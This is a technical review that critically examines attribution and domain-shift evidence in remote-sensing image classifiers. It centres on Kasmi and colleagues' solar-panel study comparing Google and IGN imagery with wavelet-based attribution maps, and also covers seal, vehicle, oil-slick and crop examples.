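The way Zhou and colleagues built the dataset gives a good reason to take the forecast seriously. They removed photographs that showed no seal on floating ice, because too many negative examples can bias training. The detector was therefore trained on less seal-free ice than a survey would contain, and had fewer examples from which to learn to distinguish dark ice from seals.

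Nobody has tested the forecast on images from other sites. According to Bent and colleagues, all the images come from a single site. Consecutive drone photographs also overlapped by 65–70%, so unless the team kept neighbouring photographs together when it split the data, some test images may show the same ice as the training images. Zhou and colleagues say that they wanted to demonstrate a workflow, not to draw conclusions about other habitats. Bent and colleagues warn that a model can produce a convincing explanation and still be unreliable in new conditions, and they call for validation across sites or seasons. Nobody has yet measured a fall in accuracy that black ice might explain, so there is no causal claim to assess.

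### Missed cars and dark slicks

In Ben Hassine's study of 748 large aerial images of vehicles, a random-mask method called D-RISE gave negative scores to buildings near some of the cars that the detector had missed, which suggested that the buildings were suppressing the detection. Ben Hassine tested this by blacking out one such building, and the detector then found the car with a confidence of 0.51, about twice the threshold of 0.25.

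This result confirms the attribution map's prediction, but only weakly. D-RISE had given the building a negative score because confidence tended to rise when masks covered it, so covering it again nearly repeats the original measurement.

The result also doesn't explain why the building mattered. Ben Hassine suggests that the detector had learned to associate vehicles with roads and garages, and that a building in front of a car didn't fit that pattern. Or the car may have blended into the building's edge until the black rectangle made it stand out. These explanations call for different training data. To choose between them, one could compare the detector's recall for many cars beside buildings with its recall for equally visible cars in the open. Ben Hassine's recommendation to train on vehicles in more varied surroundings is sensible, but one edited photograph can't show that it would work.

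Fill colour was also a concern in an earlier study of oil slicks. *Offshore Oil Slick Detection* (2022) applied SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, to networks that label each pixel of a Sentinel-1 radar image as sea or slick. The researchers divided an image into hexagons, picked one pixel, and estimated how much each hexagon contributed to that pixel's slick probability. They avoided the usual choice of filling hidden hexagons with zeros because slicks are dark in radar images and a black hexagon could look like oil. The same concern applies to seals on ice. Zhou and colleagues reported that black fill removed 100% of detections but succeeded in only 40 of 76 images. These figures presumably have different denominators, so it is unclear whether black worked better than the flat background colour or much worse.

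For a pixel inside a slick, the network's decision depended on a small area around it, and one mostly black hexagon was enough to classify the pixel as slick. An analyst might predict from this that dark patches with other causes would trigger false alarms. The researchers had prepared for that without any attribution maps, by adding training crops of slick-free sea that contained contrasting patterns, whereas the seal team discarded photographs without seals. The slick researchers also tested their networks on Nigeria, a third area absent from the training data. The seal study lacks a test on a new area. However, the slick study's explanations of single pixels do not by themselves account for any difference in accuracy between areas.

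### Background patches in agricultural classifiers

Researchers can test for reliance on the background without attribution maps. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, trained four convolutional networks on each of eight plant datasets, most of them photographed from the ground. They then tested the networks on 20 × 20 pixel patches taken from the corners and centre of each test image and enlarged to full size. Most patches showed little of the plant, so accuracy well above chance would suggest that the networks had learned to use the background.

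On the four datasets with the largest effects, mean accuracy was:

| Dataset | Whole images | Patches | Chance | With equal numbers of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% | two of four networks at chance |
| OpenSprayer | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% | all four networks above chance |
| DeepWeeds | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% | close to chance |
| Cassava | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% | some networks above chance |

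An analyst who looked only at plain accuracy on WeedCrop and DeepWeeds would diagnose a reliance on background that was mostly an effect of unequal class sizes. On WeedCrop, the networks lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when nearly all of the image was removed. But when Dalal and colleagues balanced the classes, two of the four networks fell to chance, because they had been doing little more than repeating the more common label. The pattern is even clearer on DeepWeeds, where the networks classified half the patches correctly but their recall averaged over the nine classes was about one in nine, as it would be if they gave every patch the same label.

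OpenSprayer, which includes aerial images, is the most convincing case. All four networks stayed above chance after balancing, so the patches contained information the networks could use. Dalal and colleagues can't tell whether that information was soil colour, lighting or a piece of the plant itself.

A strong background cue in the training images doesn't prove that a classifier fails on field images because it learned the backgrounds. PlantVillage is a popular collection of leaves photographed against plain backgrounds. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites a model that was trained on only eight background pixels per PlantVillage image and reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance. Disease classifiers trained on laboratory images are also known to do badly on photographs from the field,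 but these two findings don't show that the backgrounds cause the failure.

But when Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues tested networks trained on whole PlantVillage images, the networks classified enlarged patches of background with only 12.9% accuracy, compared with 6.7% by chance. The background may contain a lot of information that the networks barely use, or they may use it but fail to recognise it in an enlarged patch. Field photographs also differ from PlantVillage images in background, lighting, focus and angle. The study that reported the fall in accuracy did not isolate the effect of any of these, so the cause is still unknown.

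### From a suspicion to a test

Inspecting errors is a good way to decide which images to collect next. The seal team now has reason to photograph black ice without seals, and also boats, which YOLOv9 mistook for seals. If these guesses are wrong, the team will only have labelled some images unnecessarily. But such studies rarely support claims about why a classifier fails on new imagery, because they seldom include the new images on which its accuracy is supposed to fall.

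The seal forecast would be fairly easy to test. The team could photograph a second fjord where black ice is common and, before running the detector, write down how many false alarms they expect per thousand patches of black ice and of ordinary ice. The forecast would be correct if precision fell and most of the extra false alarms were on black ice. The team could then paint ordinary ice over the black patches, and over patches of the same size elsewhere as a comparison, to measure how much of the drop in precision the black ice caused.

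The team would need to test the remedy separately, by retraining one detector with extra images of black ice and another with the same number of extra images of ordinary ice. They would have to compare recall as well as precision, because a detector that learns to ignore dark, curved shapes on ice may also start to miss seals.

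## Paired photographs of the same roofs: which change breaks a solar-panel classifier

Kasmi and colleagues tested a solar-panel classifier on pictures of the same roofs from two different providers. This let them measure how much accuracy it lost on new imagery, and narrow down the source of the loss, before they drew any attribution maps. The seal team couldn't measure this loss for their detector because they had no photographs from a second fjord. RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, funded the solar-panel study.

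### Why a grid operator wants to find solar panels

Grid operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, but they get no power readings from most small rooftop solar systems. They estimate the output of these systems from weather data and the capacity installed in each area. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2026) describes installed capacity as the largest source of uncertainty in these estimates, ahead of the weather.

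Some of the official registries that should supply capacity figures have large gaps. The same paper compared RTE's registry with rooftop panels detected in aerial photographs. The two totals for France agreed within 3.3%, but in Corse-du-Sud, the southern half of Corsica, the registry listed only 39% of the capacity estimated from the photographs. Pakistan's national registry lists 5–6 gigawatts of small-scale solar, while independent estimates are around 30 gigawatts.

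A detector can miss many panels and still be useful for this, as long as somebody knows how many it misses. The system in the French audit found only about 61% of the panels. The team corrected for this with a simple formula:

estimated capacity = detected capacity × precision / recall

They measured precision and recall by checking samples by hand in each French department. The correction fails if new photographs lower recall and nobody notices. When Kasmi and colleagues switched image providers, recall fell from about 0.98 to about 0.30, and precision from about 0.98 to about 0.85. An operator who kept using the old rates after a similar drop would report about a third of the real capacity.

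### Changing one thing at a time

The paired pictures come from a public dataset described in *A crowdsourced dataset of aerial images with annotated solar photovoltaic arrays* (Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues, 2022). Kasmi and colleagues started from locations that panel owners had reported to a French non-profit association. They downloaded 28,807 pictures from Google at 0.1 metres per pixel and 17,325 from IGN, the French mapping agency, at 0.2 metres per pixel. Volunteers clicked on any panel they saw and then drew its outline. They outlined nothing in more than half of the pictures, sometimes because the reported location was wrong and presumably sometimes because the photograph was older than the panel. These pictures are useful as examples of roofs without panels. About 7,000 installations have outlines in pictures from both providers.

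A switch from Google to IGN changes both the acquisition conditions and the ground sampling distance. To separate the two, Kasmi and colleagues shrank the Google images to 0.2 metres per pixel and trained a ResNet-50 on them. (They could have enlarged the IGN images instead, but that would have meant inventing detail.) They then tested the network on four sets of images:

| Test images | What changed | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
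|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.2 m per pixel | nothing | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Google, 0.2 m, outside France | geography | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Google, 0.1 m | ground sampling distance | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| IGN, 0.2 m | acquisition conditions | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The new acquisition conditions did by far the most damage. The network missed 68% of the panels in the IGN images, compared with 1% in the Google images it was trained for.

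The figures for IGN are slightly inconsistent, though the conclusion is the same either way. The published table pairs the false positive rate of 0.03 with a true negative rate of 0.95, but the two must add up to 1. Another table in the same article gives lower values for the unmodified network on IGN images, with an F1 of 0.44 and a recall of 0.30. These match the raw counts in the workshop version, *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition of Remote Sensing* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023), so they are probably safer to use.

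The two declines also look different in kind. On Google images at 0.1 metres per pixel, the network missed 19% of the panels but raised almost no false alarms. This pattern would be expected if its probabilities had only shifted downwards, and a lower threshold might then recover most of the missed panels. On IGN images, recall fell and false alarms rose from 36 to 99. No threshold can make the network match its performance on Google images, because it has become worse at telling roofs with panels from roofs without them.

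The experiment tested changes in ground sampling distance only from coarse to fine, so it does not cover the opposite change, which an operator may well face. Two images with the same metres per pixel can also differ in sharpness. Kasmi and colleagues later compared the two sets by eye and blurred the Google images to remove details that the IGN images lacked. Some of the drop in performance in the last row may therefore come from lower effective resolution, which could equally be counted as a change in resolution.

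A reviewer of Kasmi and colleagues' article noted in the published peer review that the raw data show only the combined effect of resolution and acquisition conditions, and that the researchers could separate the two only by resampling. The reviewer suggested testing images from both providers at both resolutions, which would also show whether the two changes make each other worse.

### Training on IGN images instead

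Kasmi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, training a network on IGN images and testing it on the shrunken Google images. The raw counts from the workshop version cover all four combinations:

| Trained on | Tested on | Panel images found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google | 1,891 of 1,930 | 36 of 2,391 | 0.98 |
| Google | IGN | 566 of 1,901 | 99 of 2,420 | 0.44 |
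| IGN | IGN | 1,818 of 1,901 | 428 of 2,420 | 0.88 |
| IGN | Google | 1,815 of 1,930 | 264 of 2,391 | 0.91 |

The network trained on IGN images found 96% of the panels in them, so the failure can't be explained by photographs too poor to show the panels. The IGN images do seem somewhat harder, since even a network trained on them reaches only 0.88. The fall from 0.98 to 0.44 therefore divides roughly into 0.10 for harder images and 0.44 for the mismatch between training and test images.

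The mismatch hurts only the network trained on Google images. The network trained on IGN images did better on Google's images than on its own. A measure of how different the two sets of images are would be the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this. The damage must also depend on what each network learned. A plausible explanation is that the Google network learned to use fine details that are missing from IGN images, while the IGN network never had the chance to. The counts alone can't confirm this, and Kasmi and colleagues looked for the mechanism using attribution maps that separate details by size.

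They conclude that higher resolution does not necessarily improve robustness. But both networks were trained on images at 0.2 metres per pixel, so the result is about image quality at a fixed ground sampling distance.

The IGN network also has a high false positive rate, which its F1 only partly reflects. It flagged 18% of the panel-free IGN images, against 4% for the Google network. Flagging images more readily helps it find panels in unfamiliar images, and the Google network might have narrowed the gap with a lower threshold. Measuring by how much would require comparing the two networks at the same false positive rate.

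False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where 44% of the images show a panel. If only one crop in 50 showed one, the IGN network's precision on IGN images would be about 0.10. An operator who chose this network for its robustness would need to filter its detections.

### Does the output change more where the pictures differ more?

Average scores can't show which pairs of photographs caused the trouble. Kasmi and colleagues therefore compared the Google network's output on both pictures of each scene in the test set, 4,321 pairs in all. For each pair they calculated the change in the predicted probability of a panel:

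Δp = |p(IGN) − p(Google)|

A Δp near 0 means the provider made almost no difference to the output, while a Δp near 1 means the network gave opposite answers for the same scene, both with high confidence.

They then compared the coarse content of the two pictures, meaning patterns larger than 8 pixels, or 1.6 metres on the ground. That is about the length of one solar module, so the coarse content includes the overall shape of an array but not the fine lines within it. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

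The correlation between similarity and Δp was −0.41, so the output tended to change more when the coarse content differed more. A straight-line relationship accounts for about 17% of the variance in Δp (the square of the correlation). With a simpler measure, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' coarse content, the correlation was 0.25 and the share only 6%. Kasmi and colleagues report that both correlations are highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵), but with 4,321 pairs a correlation of about 0.07 would also reach that level.

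They take the result as support for the idea that the network is sensitive to distortions of coarse patterns. The support is modest, because pictures that differ in coarse content probably differ in fine detail too, for example because one was hazier. The correlation could therefore arise even if only the fine detail mattered. Repeating the calculation for fine detail would help to separate the two explanations.

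More than half of the pairs show no panel. The network correctly gave most of these pictures a low probability regardless of provider, so their Δp is usually small. If panel-free scenes also look more alike across providers, part of the correlation reflects the type of scene and not the network's sensitivity to coarse patterns. Calculating the correlation separately for scenes with and without panels would remove this problem.

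However, the 17% may understate the connection. A classifier's output often jumps from near 1 to near 0 once an image crosses some threshold, and a straight line fits such a jump badly. A low share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that coarse content is unimportant.

### What the pairs can and can't isolate

Both pictures show the same place, which rules out several common explanations for a fall in accuracy. The IGN images don't contain unfamiliar styles of roof or models of panel, and panels are about as common in them (44.0% of images) as in the Google images (44.7%). Something about the photographs themselves therefore made the classifier fail. This conclusion is much firmer than any that could be drawn about black ice from the seal maps, and it didn't require an attribution method.

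The scenes are not quite identical, however. In their preprint, Kasmi and colleagues describe them as "(almost) unchanged" and note that the providers may have photographed them on different dates. A tree may have grown over a roof, or an owner added a panel, between the two pictures. According to the labels, at least 29 scenes have a panel in one picture and not in the other, which is far too few to explain 1,335 missed panels.

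A more serious limitation is that the acquisition conditions all change together, so an operator can't use the benchmark to decide whether to correct the colours, sharpen the images or choose photographs from a different month. The benchmark also doesn't support a claim about what caused the failure, because it doesn't show which cue the network had relied on and could no longer use.

Researchers could separate the effects of the remaining differences between providers by editing the Google images to match one property of the IGN images at a time, such as colour balance or noise, and checking how much of the fall in performance each edit reproduces. They could also keep the provider fixed and change the date. France already has data for this in *OpenPVMapper*, a national map of rooftop panels, where most departments have two to four sets of detections from IGN photographs of different years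 (Kasmi, 2026). When a later set lacks a panel that an earlier one contained, the database keeps the panel, because one miss does not prove that the owner removed it. Checking a sample of these disappearances by hand would show how often the detector missed a panel that was still there. The change of date may not explain all of these misses, because IGN may also have changed cameras between surveys.

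### Is geography really harmless?

The F1 stayed at 0.98 outside France, but the foreign images came from places nearby, so this is weak evidence that a panel classifier will work anywhere if the image source stays the same. Kasmi and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the effect of geography. They cite earlier work on Portugal, where a model with extra training on images from a nearby country such as France did better than one transferred directly from the United States.

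Recent tests on more distant locations do find losses in performance. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Global Photovoltaic Assessment*, Guo and Weng (2025) trained several models on 2,000 small Google Maps image tiles from Santa Ana, California, and tested them on Google Maps images of other cities around the world. Conventional networks such as ResNet-152 did much worse in places with different roofs and light, such as Kuwait City and São Paulo. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, lost only 0.04 in F1 in Sydney and 0.03 in Oxford.

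These results are compatible with the French ones. A network trained on one Californian city has little chance to learn what roofs elsewhere look like, whereas Kasmi and colleagues trained their network on thousands of roofs across France and then tested it on similar roofs nearby.

Guo and Weng's test does not fully isolate geography either. They kept the zoom level fixed, but in Google's map projection a pixel at that zoom covers about a quarter less distance in Oxford than in Santa Ana. Google also assembles its maps from many suppliers' images, so cameras and dates probably varied between cities. The small losses for GPT-4o are uncertain because each city's 480 test tiles may come from as few as 30 larger images.

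Averages over many regions can also hide local failures. *Spatio-Temporal Detection of Photovoltaic Systems on Industrial Building Rooftops* (2026) tested a classifier on each German state after leaving that state out of the training data. Mean accuracy was 84.6%, close to the 85.2% on an ordinary test set, but individual states ranged from 91.2% in Hamburg to 74.2% in Hessen. The classifier is less accurate on smaller roofs, but it still scored 80.2% on the smallest ones in the ordinary test, so a high share of small roofs is unlikely to explain all of Hessen's shortfall.

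## Attribution by scale: what the solar-panel classifier relied on

The paired photographs showed that something about the IGN images makes a classifier trained on Google images miss most solar panels, but not which visual cue it had lost. In the second half of their study, Kasmi and colleagues looked for that cue with attribution maps that separate an image's fine details from its larger patterns. They conclude that the classifier relies on noisy details at the finest scales and on coarse patterns that change between providers, and they use this diagnosis to design a remedy.

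### What Grad-CAM left unexplained

Grad-CAM had not helped much. When the network correctly found a panel, the map highlighted a small area around it. On false alarms, the map also highlighted a small area, usually containing an object that resembled a panel, such as a shade house with the colour and shape of a panel or verandas with grooved roofs. The maps could not show whether the colour, the outline or the grooves had triggered the detection. When the network missed a panel, the map highlighted no particular area.

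The maps for missed panels were diffuse partly because of which output the researchers explained. For every image that the network classified as "no panel", they mapped the "no panel" output. Evidence that a scene contains no panel is spread over the whole scene, so even a perfect network would produce a diffuse map, and the maps for correct rejections looked the same. A map of the "panel" output might have shown whether the array raised that score. Even so, Grad-CAM could not have separated the outline of an array from the lines inside it, because both are in the same place.

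### Splitting an image by scale

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a set of coefficients, each of which describes a pattern of a certain size at a certain place. The simplest kind uses only averages and differences. Take a row of four pixels with the values 8, 6, 7 and 3:

1. Average each pair of neighbours, which gives 7 and 5. Half the difference within each pair, 1 and 2, records the fine details.
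2. Do the same to the two averages. Their average is 6, and half their difference, 1, records a coarser detail.

The numbers 6, 1, 1 and 2 are enough to rebuild the original row. Adding and subtracting the coarse detail gives 6 + 1 = 7 and 6 − 1 = 5. Doing the same with the fine details turns 7 into 8 and 6, and 5 into 7 and 3. Setting the last coefficient to zero before rebuilding gives 8, 6, 5 and 5, which removes the contrast within the right-hand pair but leaves its average brightness and the rest of the row unchanged.

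In a two-dimensional image, each level has horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. Kasmi and colleagues used three levels, which produce nine sets of details and a coarse remainder containing everything larger than 8 pixels. Multiplying a size in pixels by the ground sampling distance gives the size on the ground:

| Component | Size in pixels | At 0.1 m per pixel | At 0.2 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
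| Finest details | 1–2 | 0.1–0.2 m | 0.2–0.4 m |
| Medium details | 2–4 | 0.2–0.4 m | 0.4–0.8 m |
| Largest details | 4–8 | 0.4–0.8 m | 0.8–1.6 m |
| Coarse remainder | over 8 | over 0.8 m | over 1.6 m |

Kasmi and colleagues equate details of 1–2 pixels in Google images with objects 0.1–0.2 metres in size. That is correct for the original images, but they trained the classifier on images shrunk to 0.2 metres per pixel, so the last column applies. The slip affects their diagnosis because they blame the poor generalisation on content at the 0.1–0.2 metre scale that appears only in Google images, and shrinking the images removes nearly all such content before training. The network probably relied on content at least 0.2 metres across.

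### Scoring each scale and place

The wavelet scale attribution method, or WCAM, comes from Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*. It adapts a method that Fel, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, developed for regions of pixels. WCAM alters wavelet coefficients instead:

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the image.
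2. Lay a grid of 28 × 28 cells over the coefficients and draw a mask, which assigns a strength to each of the 784 cells.
3. Weaken the coefficients in each cell according to the mask, then reverse the transform to get an altered image.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its output.
5. Repeat with many masks, and estimate how much of the variation in the output involves each cell.

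The score in the last step is the total Sobol index. For a component k of the image, it is the share of the output's variance that comes from changing k, either alone or in combination with other components:

S(k) = average of [variance of f when only k changes] / total variance of f

For example, suppose that a network reports a panel only if it finds both the gridlines between the modules and the outline of the array:

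| | Outline present | Outline removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gridlines present | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gridlines removed | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the output has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.12. With the outline present, removing the gridlines lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1, so the variance is 0.16. Without the outline, the gridlines make no difference, so the variance is 0. These two variances average 0.08, which gives the gridlines an index of 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.67. The outline has the same index. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the variance from the interaction between the two features.

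Three properties of this index matter for missed panels. It has no sign, so a patch of roof that lowers the panel probability can score as high as one that raises it. It also depends on what else is in the image. If a new camera blurs away the gridlines in the example, removing the outline no longer changes the output, so the outline's importance drops to zero even though it is as visible as before. Finally, the index is a share of the output's total variance. If the output stays close to 0 whatever the mask removes, the map shows shares of tiny fluctuations and can look as definite as one for a confident detection.

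The method also takes a lot of computation. With K cells and N samples, it runs the classifier N(K + 2) times, or 786 times per sample on the standard grid. With only eight samples, one image would take 6,288 runs, compared with 64 for the occlusion maps described earlier.

A WCAM map locates fine details more precisely than coarse ones. In a three-level transform, the finest details occupy 588 of the 784 cells, and each cell covers a fourteenth of the image's width. The coarse remainder is only three and a half cells wide, so each of its cells covers more than a quarter of the image's width and can hardly separate a panel from the roof around it. Because the remainder doesn't fill a whole number of cells, some cells also mix it with details of 4–8 pixels.

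Kasmi and colleagues tested WCAM on 100 everyday photographs by measuring how well its scores predicted the fall in a network's output when parts of an image were removed. For a ResNet-50, the design they later used for solar panels, the correlation was 0.19, against 0.11 for both integrated gradients and WCAM's pixel-based parent method. When they summed the scores across scales to produce an ordinary location map, the correlation fell to −0.04, the lowest of any method they tested on that network. WCAM's information about size is therefore better supported than its information about location, although 0.19 is not a high correlation.

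### Panels that disappeared

In the clearest example from the solar-panel study, the network found an array in the Google image but missed it in the IGN image. Its output on the Google image depended mainly on a gridded pattern at the scale of 4–8 pixels. This pattern is absent from the IGN image, which Kasmi and colleagues say explains why the network missed the array. With the corrected conversion, 4–8 pixels is 0.8–1.6 metres, about the size of a single module, so the grid probably consists of the frames between modules.

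Other examples are harder to interpret. In one, the coarse remainder is important on both images, but on the IGN image the importance is scattered over several places, including objects beside the panel. In an example from the workshop version, Kasmi and colleagues point out details that are visible in both images but important only in the Google one, and conclude that the model no longer "sees" them. The example of the gridlines and the outline suggests that the network may still respond to those details, but that they can't change the output once another necessary cue is missing. The maps therefore don't show which cue the change of provider damaged.

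The workshop version also plots the predicted probability of a panel for the same scenes in both providers' images. When the network misses a panel, this probability usually drops from near 1 to near 0. Kasmi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that a critical component is missing from the image. The drop is only weak evidence of this, because classifiers often give extreme probabilities and the gradual loss of several cues could have the same effect.

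WCAM reveals more about false alarms than Grad-CAM does. In one IGN image, the high scores follow the shape of a roof that resembles the outline of an array. In a Google image with a real panel, the panel is important at three scales, whereas a nearby swimming pool is important only at 4–8 pixels. But an analyst still has to guess what a pattern of that size is. The workshop version suggests that detecting one panel depends more on the finest details because the panel has no frame, which is plausible but untested.

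The examples also fit the overall diagnosis poorly. The diagnosis attributes the failure to the finest details and to patterns larger than 8 pixels, but the clearest example involves a pattern between those sizes. If all of this is right, the change of provider disrupts at least three of the four size ranges the method distinguishes, so the operator has learned little about what to fix.

The claim about cause could be tested directly, because the wavelet transform is reversible and the images come in pairs. For an IGN image with a missed panel, a researcher could replace the coefficients at 4–8 pixels with those from the Google image of the same roof, rebuild the image and run the classifier again. If the classifier then detected the panel, the loss of that pattern would have been at least part of the cause. Repeating this at each scale for all 1,335 missed panels would show how many misses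 each scale accounts for. The two images would have to line up to within a pixel or so at the finest scale. The hybrid images might also cause errors themselves, so the researcher should make the same swap in an equal-sized area away from the panel as a control.

### Do the maps change when the output does?

Kasmi and colleagues made one attempt to test the maps in bulk. They summarised each map as a profile of ten numbers, which give the importance of the coarse remainder and of each of the nine sets of details. For each pair of images, they measured the distance between the Google profile and the IGN profile. If changes in what the network relies on accompany changes in its output, pairs with a larger distance should also have a larger shift in the panel probability.

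The correlation was 0.18, with a p-value of 0.19. Using the full maps instead of the summary, it was 0.17, with the same p-value. Correlations this weak could easily arise by chance, so they don't establish Kasmi and colleagues' claim that WCAM "consistently captures" the change in the model's behaviour.

It doesn't show the opposite either. These p-values imply a sample of about 50 to 60 of the test set's 4,321 pairs. With 55 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.09 to 0.43. The true correlation could be zero, or as strong as the one between the images' coarse similarity and the shift in probability, which was 0.41 in size. A study would need about 240 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.18.

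The number of classifier runs is probably why the sample was so small. At eight samples per image, mapping all 4,321 pairs would take about 54 million runs. The group's later method, the Wavelet Attribution Method or WAM, removes this obstacle by using gradients. If z stands for the wavelet coefficients and x for the image rebuilt from them, the chain rule gives the effect of each coefficient on the output:

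∂f/∂z = ∂f/∂x × ∂x/∂z

Scoring every coefficient takes one forward and one backward run. Kasmi and colleagues also offer a smoothed version and one based on integrated gradients. Even with 50 steps per image, the integrated-gradients version would need fewer than half a million forward and backward runs for the solar-panel test set.

WAM did well in a test on 1,000 everyday photographs. The researchers restored the highest-scoring parts to an empty image, then deleted them from the full image, and scored each method by the difference between the network's average outputs in the two cases. The integrated version of WAM scored 0.370, although the two averages they report for it differ by 0.398. Grad-CAM scored 0.061 and integrated gradients on pixels scored 0.000. The comparison may favour wavelets if each method restored its own kind of part, because a few coarse coefficients make a blurry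 but recognisable picture, while a few scattered pixels do not.

They also used WAM to compare an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained ones, whose training images included small alterations designed to fool the network. The adversarially trained networks relied more on coarse patterns, which matches the earlier WCAM result and previous work on robustness. But this does not necessarily protect a solar-panel classifier from a new camera, since Kasmi and colleagues argue that coarse patterns are part of what changed between the Google and IGN images.

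Repeating the profile comparison with WAM on every pair would settle whether the correlation is real, but it would provide little evidence about cause. A network's maps and output come from the same computation, so they would likely change together whatever had gone wrong in the image.

### A comparison model that had not learned the task

The claim that the network relies on coarse patterns and noise also rests on a comparison with a scattering transform, which is a fixed series of wavelet filters. Kasmi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the filters' output. Because training does not change the filters, the researchers know what information the classifier receives, and they describe it as clean details at the scale of two pixels.

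The rest of their argument is by elimination. The scattering model had an F1 of 0.57 on Google images and 0.59 on IGN images, so they conclude that clean, fine details carry over from one provider to the other. The model also raised many false alarms, so these details must be poor at distinguishing panels from other things. The neural network distinguishes panels very well on Google images, so it must be using patterns larger than 8 pixels together with noise.

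However, both F1 scores are lower than those of a program that ignores the image and always answers "panel". If a share p of the images contains a panel, such a program has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, and therefore:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Panels appear in 1,901 of the 4,321 IGN images (44%), so a classifier that always answers "panel" scores 0.61 on them. It scores 0.62 on the Google images and would score the same on images from any new provider with the same share of panels. Stable performance at this level therefore does not show which features are transferable.

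On Google images, the published table gives the scattering model a true positive rate of 0.89 and a false negative rate of 0.48, but these rates should add up to 1. The false positive and false negative columns most likely show the share of "panel" answers that were wrong and the share of "no panel" answers that were wrong, respectively. This reading fits the numbers to within about 0.01 for both the scattering model and the random classifier in the same table.

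If so, the first two columns are correct, and they show that the scattering model failed to separate images with panels from those without. It flagged 89% of the Google images with a panel and 90% of those without one. On IGN images, it flagged 54% and 69%. These rates imply an F1 of about 0.45 on IGN images instead of the printed 0.59, so the model's performance was not stable between Google and IGN images. A simpler variant with one layer of filters was no better on Google images, where it flagged 84% of the images with panels and 91% of those without.

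The model had thus failed to learn the task on images from its own training provider, so its errors are not evidence of what the neural network uses. Kasmi and colleagues suspect that small objects in aerial images are too hard for it. By their formula, the two-layer version represents an image with just 128 numbers, which may be too few to capture a panel on one roof. The comparison would be informative with a scattering model that did well on Google images, perhaps one that keeps more information about location.

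### Blurring the training images

The remedy claim received a more substantial test. Kasmi and colleagues reasoned that new acquisition conditions mainly disturb fine details, so a network trained without them should be more robust. They trained one network on blurred Google images. For another, they also set a random 20% of the wavelet coefficients to zero, separately in each colour band. (Their preprint says that this perturbation targets specific scales, whereas the published article says that it acts on all of them.) For comparison, they used three standard recipes that vary the training images in more general ways, called AutoAugment, AugMix and RandAugment. Combining the published scores with the counts in the workshop version gives:

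| Training images | IGN panels found (of 1,901) | IGN false alarms (of 2,420) | F1 on IGN | F1 on Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, no remedy | 566 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Google, AutoAugment | 598 | 102 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Google, AugMix | 624 | 102 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Google, RandAugment | 707 | 140 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Google, blur and wavelet perturbation | 896 | 306 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Google, blur only | 1,855 | 1,224 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
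| IGN | 1,818 | 428 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| None: always "panel" | 1,901 | 2,420 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Blur alone has the highest F1 of any network trained on Google images, but it flagged 51% of the IGN images without panels. If only one image in 50 showed a panel, it would raise about 25 false alarms for every panel found. Kasmi and colleagues sensibly reject it as unreliable, but they mistakenly write that blurring reduces recall to 0.6. Its precision is 0.60, and its recall is 0.98.

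They prefer the combination with wavelet perturbation, which they say improves accuracy without sacrificing precision or recall. But with it, the classifier found 330 more panels than with no remedy and raised 207 more false alarms, so precision fell from 0.85 to 0.75. Its F1 of 0.58 is still below the 0.61 for always answering "panel", though F1 is a poor guide on this test set because it doesn't count correct rejections of images without panels.

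A fairer measure is the average of recall and the share of panel-free images that the network correctly rejects. Any program that ignores the image scores 0.50. The network scores 0.63 without a remedy, 0.66 with RandAugment, 0.67 with blur and wavelet perturbation, 0.74 with blur alone and 0.89 when trained on IGN images. The preferred remedy, blur with wavelet perturbation, recovers about a sixth of the gap between no remedy and training on IGN images, and it hardly beats RandAugment, which involves no diagnosis of scale.

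Some of the gain may also come from flagging more images in general, as with the network trained on IGN images. A comparison at the same false positive rate would show how much.

Both networks trained on blurred images also did worse on Google images. With blur alone, the F1 gap between the two providers shrank from 0.54 to 0.08, but about a third of that reduction came from the lower F1 on Google images. One likely reason is that the researchers blurred only the training images, so the network was tested on sharper Google images than it had learned from. Blurring the test images as well would be easy to try.

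Kasmi and colleagues chose the strength of the blur by comparing Google and IGN images side by side and removing details missing from the IGN ones, so their claim that the technique uses no information about the IGN dataset is not quite true. A single setting chosen by eye leaks only a little information, but it means nobody knows how well the same blur would work for a third provider whose images they had not inspected.

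The results give some support to the claim that the original network relied on details that are weaker in IGN images. Blurring raised recall on IGN images from 0.30 to 0.98, far more than any of the standard recipes did. The network trained on IGN images also did well on images from both providers, and it may never have had such details to learn from. These two findings are better evidence for the diagnosis than the scattering model or the correlation between profiles.

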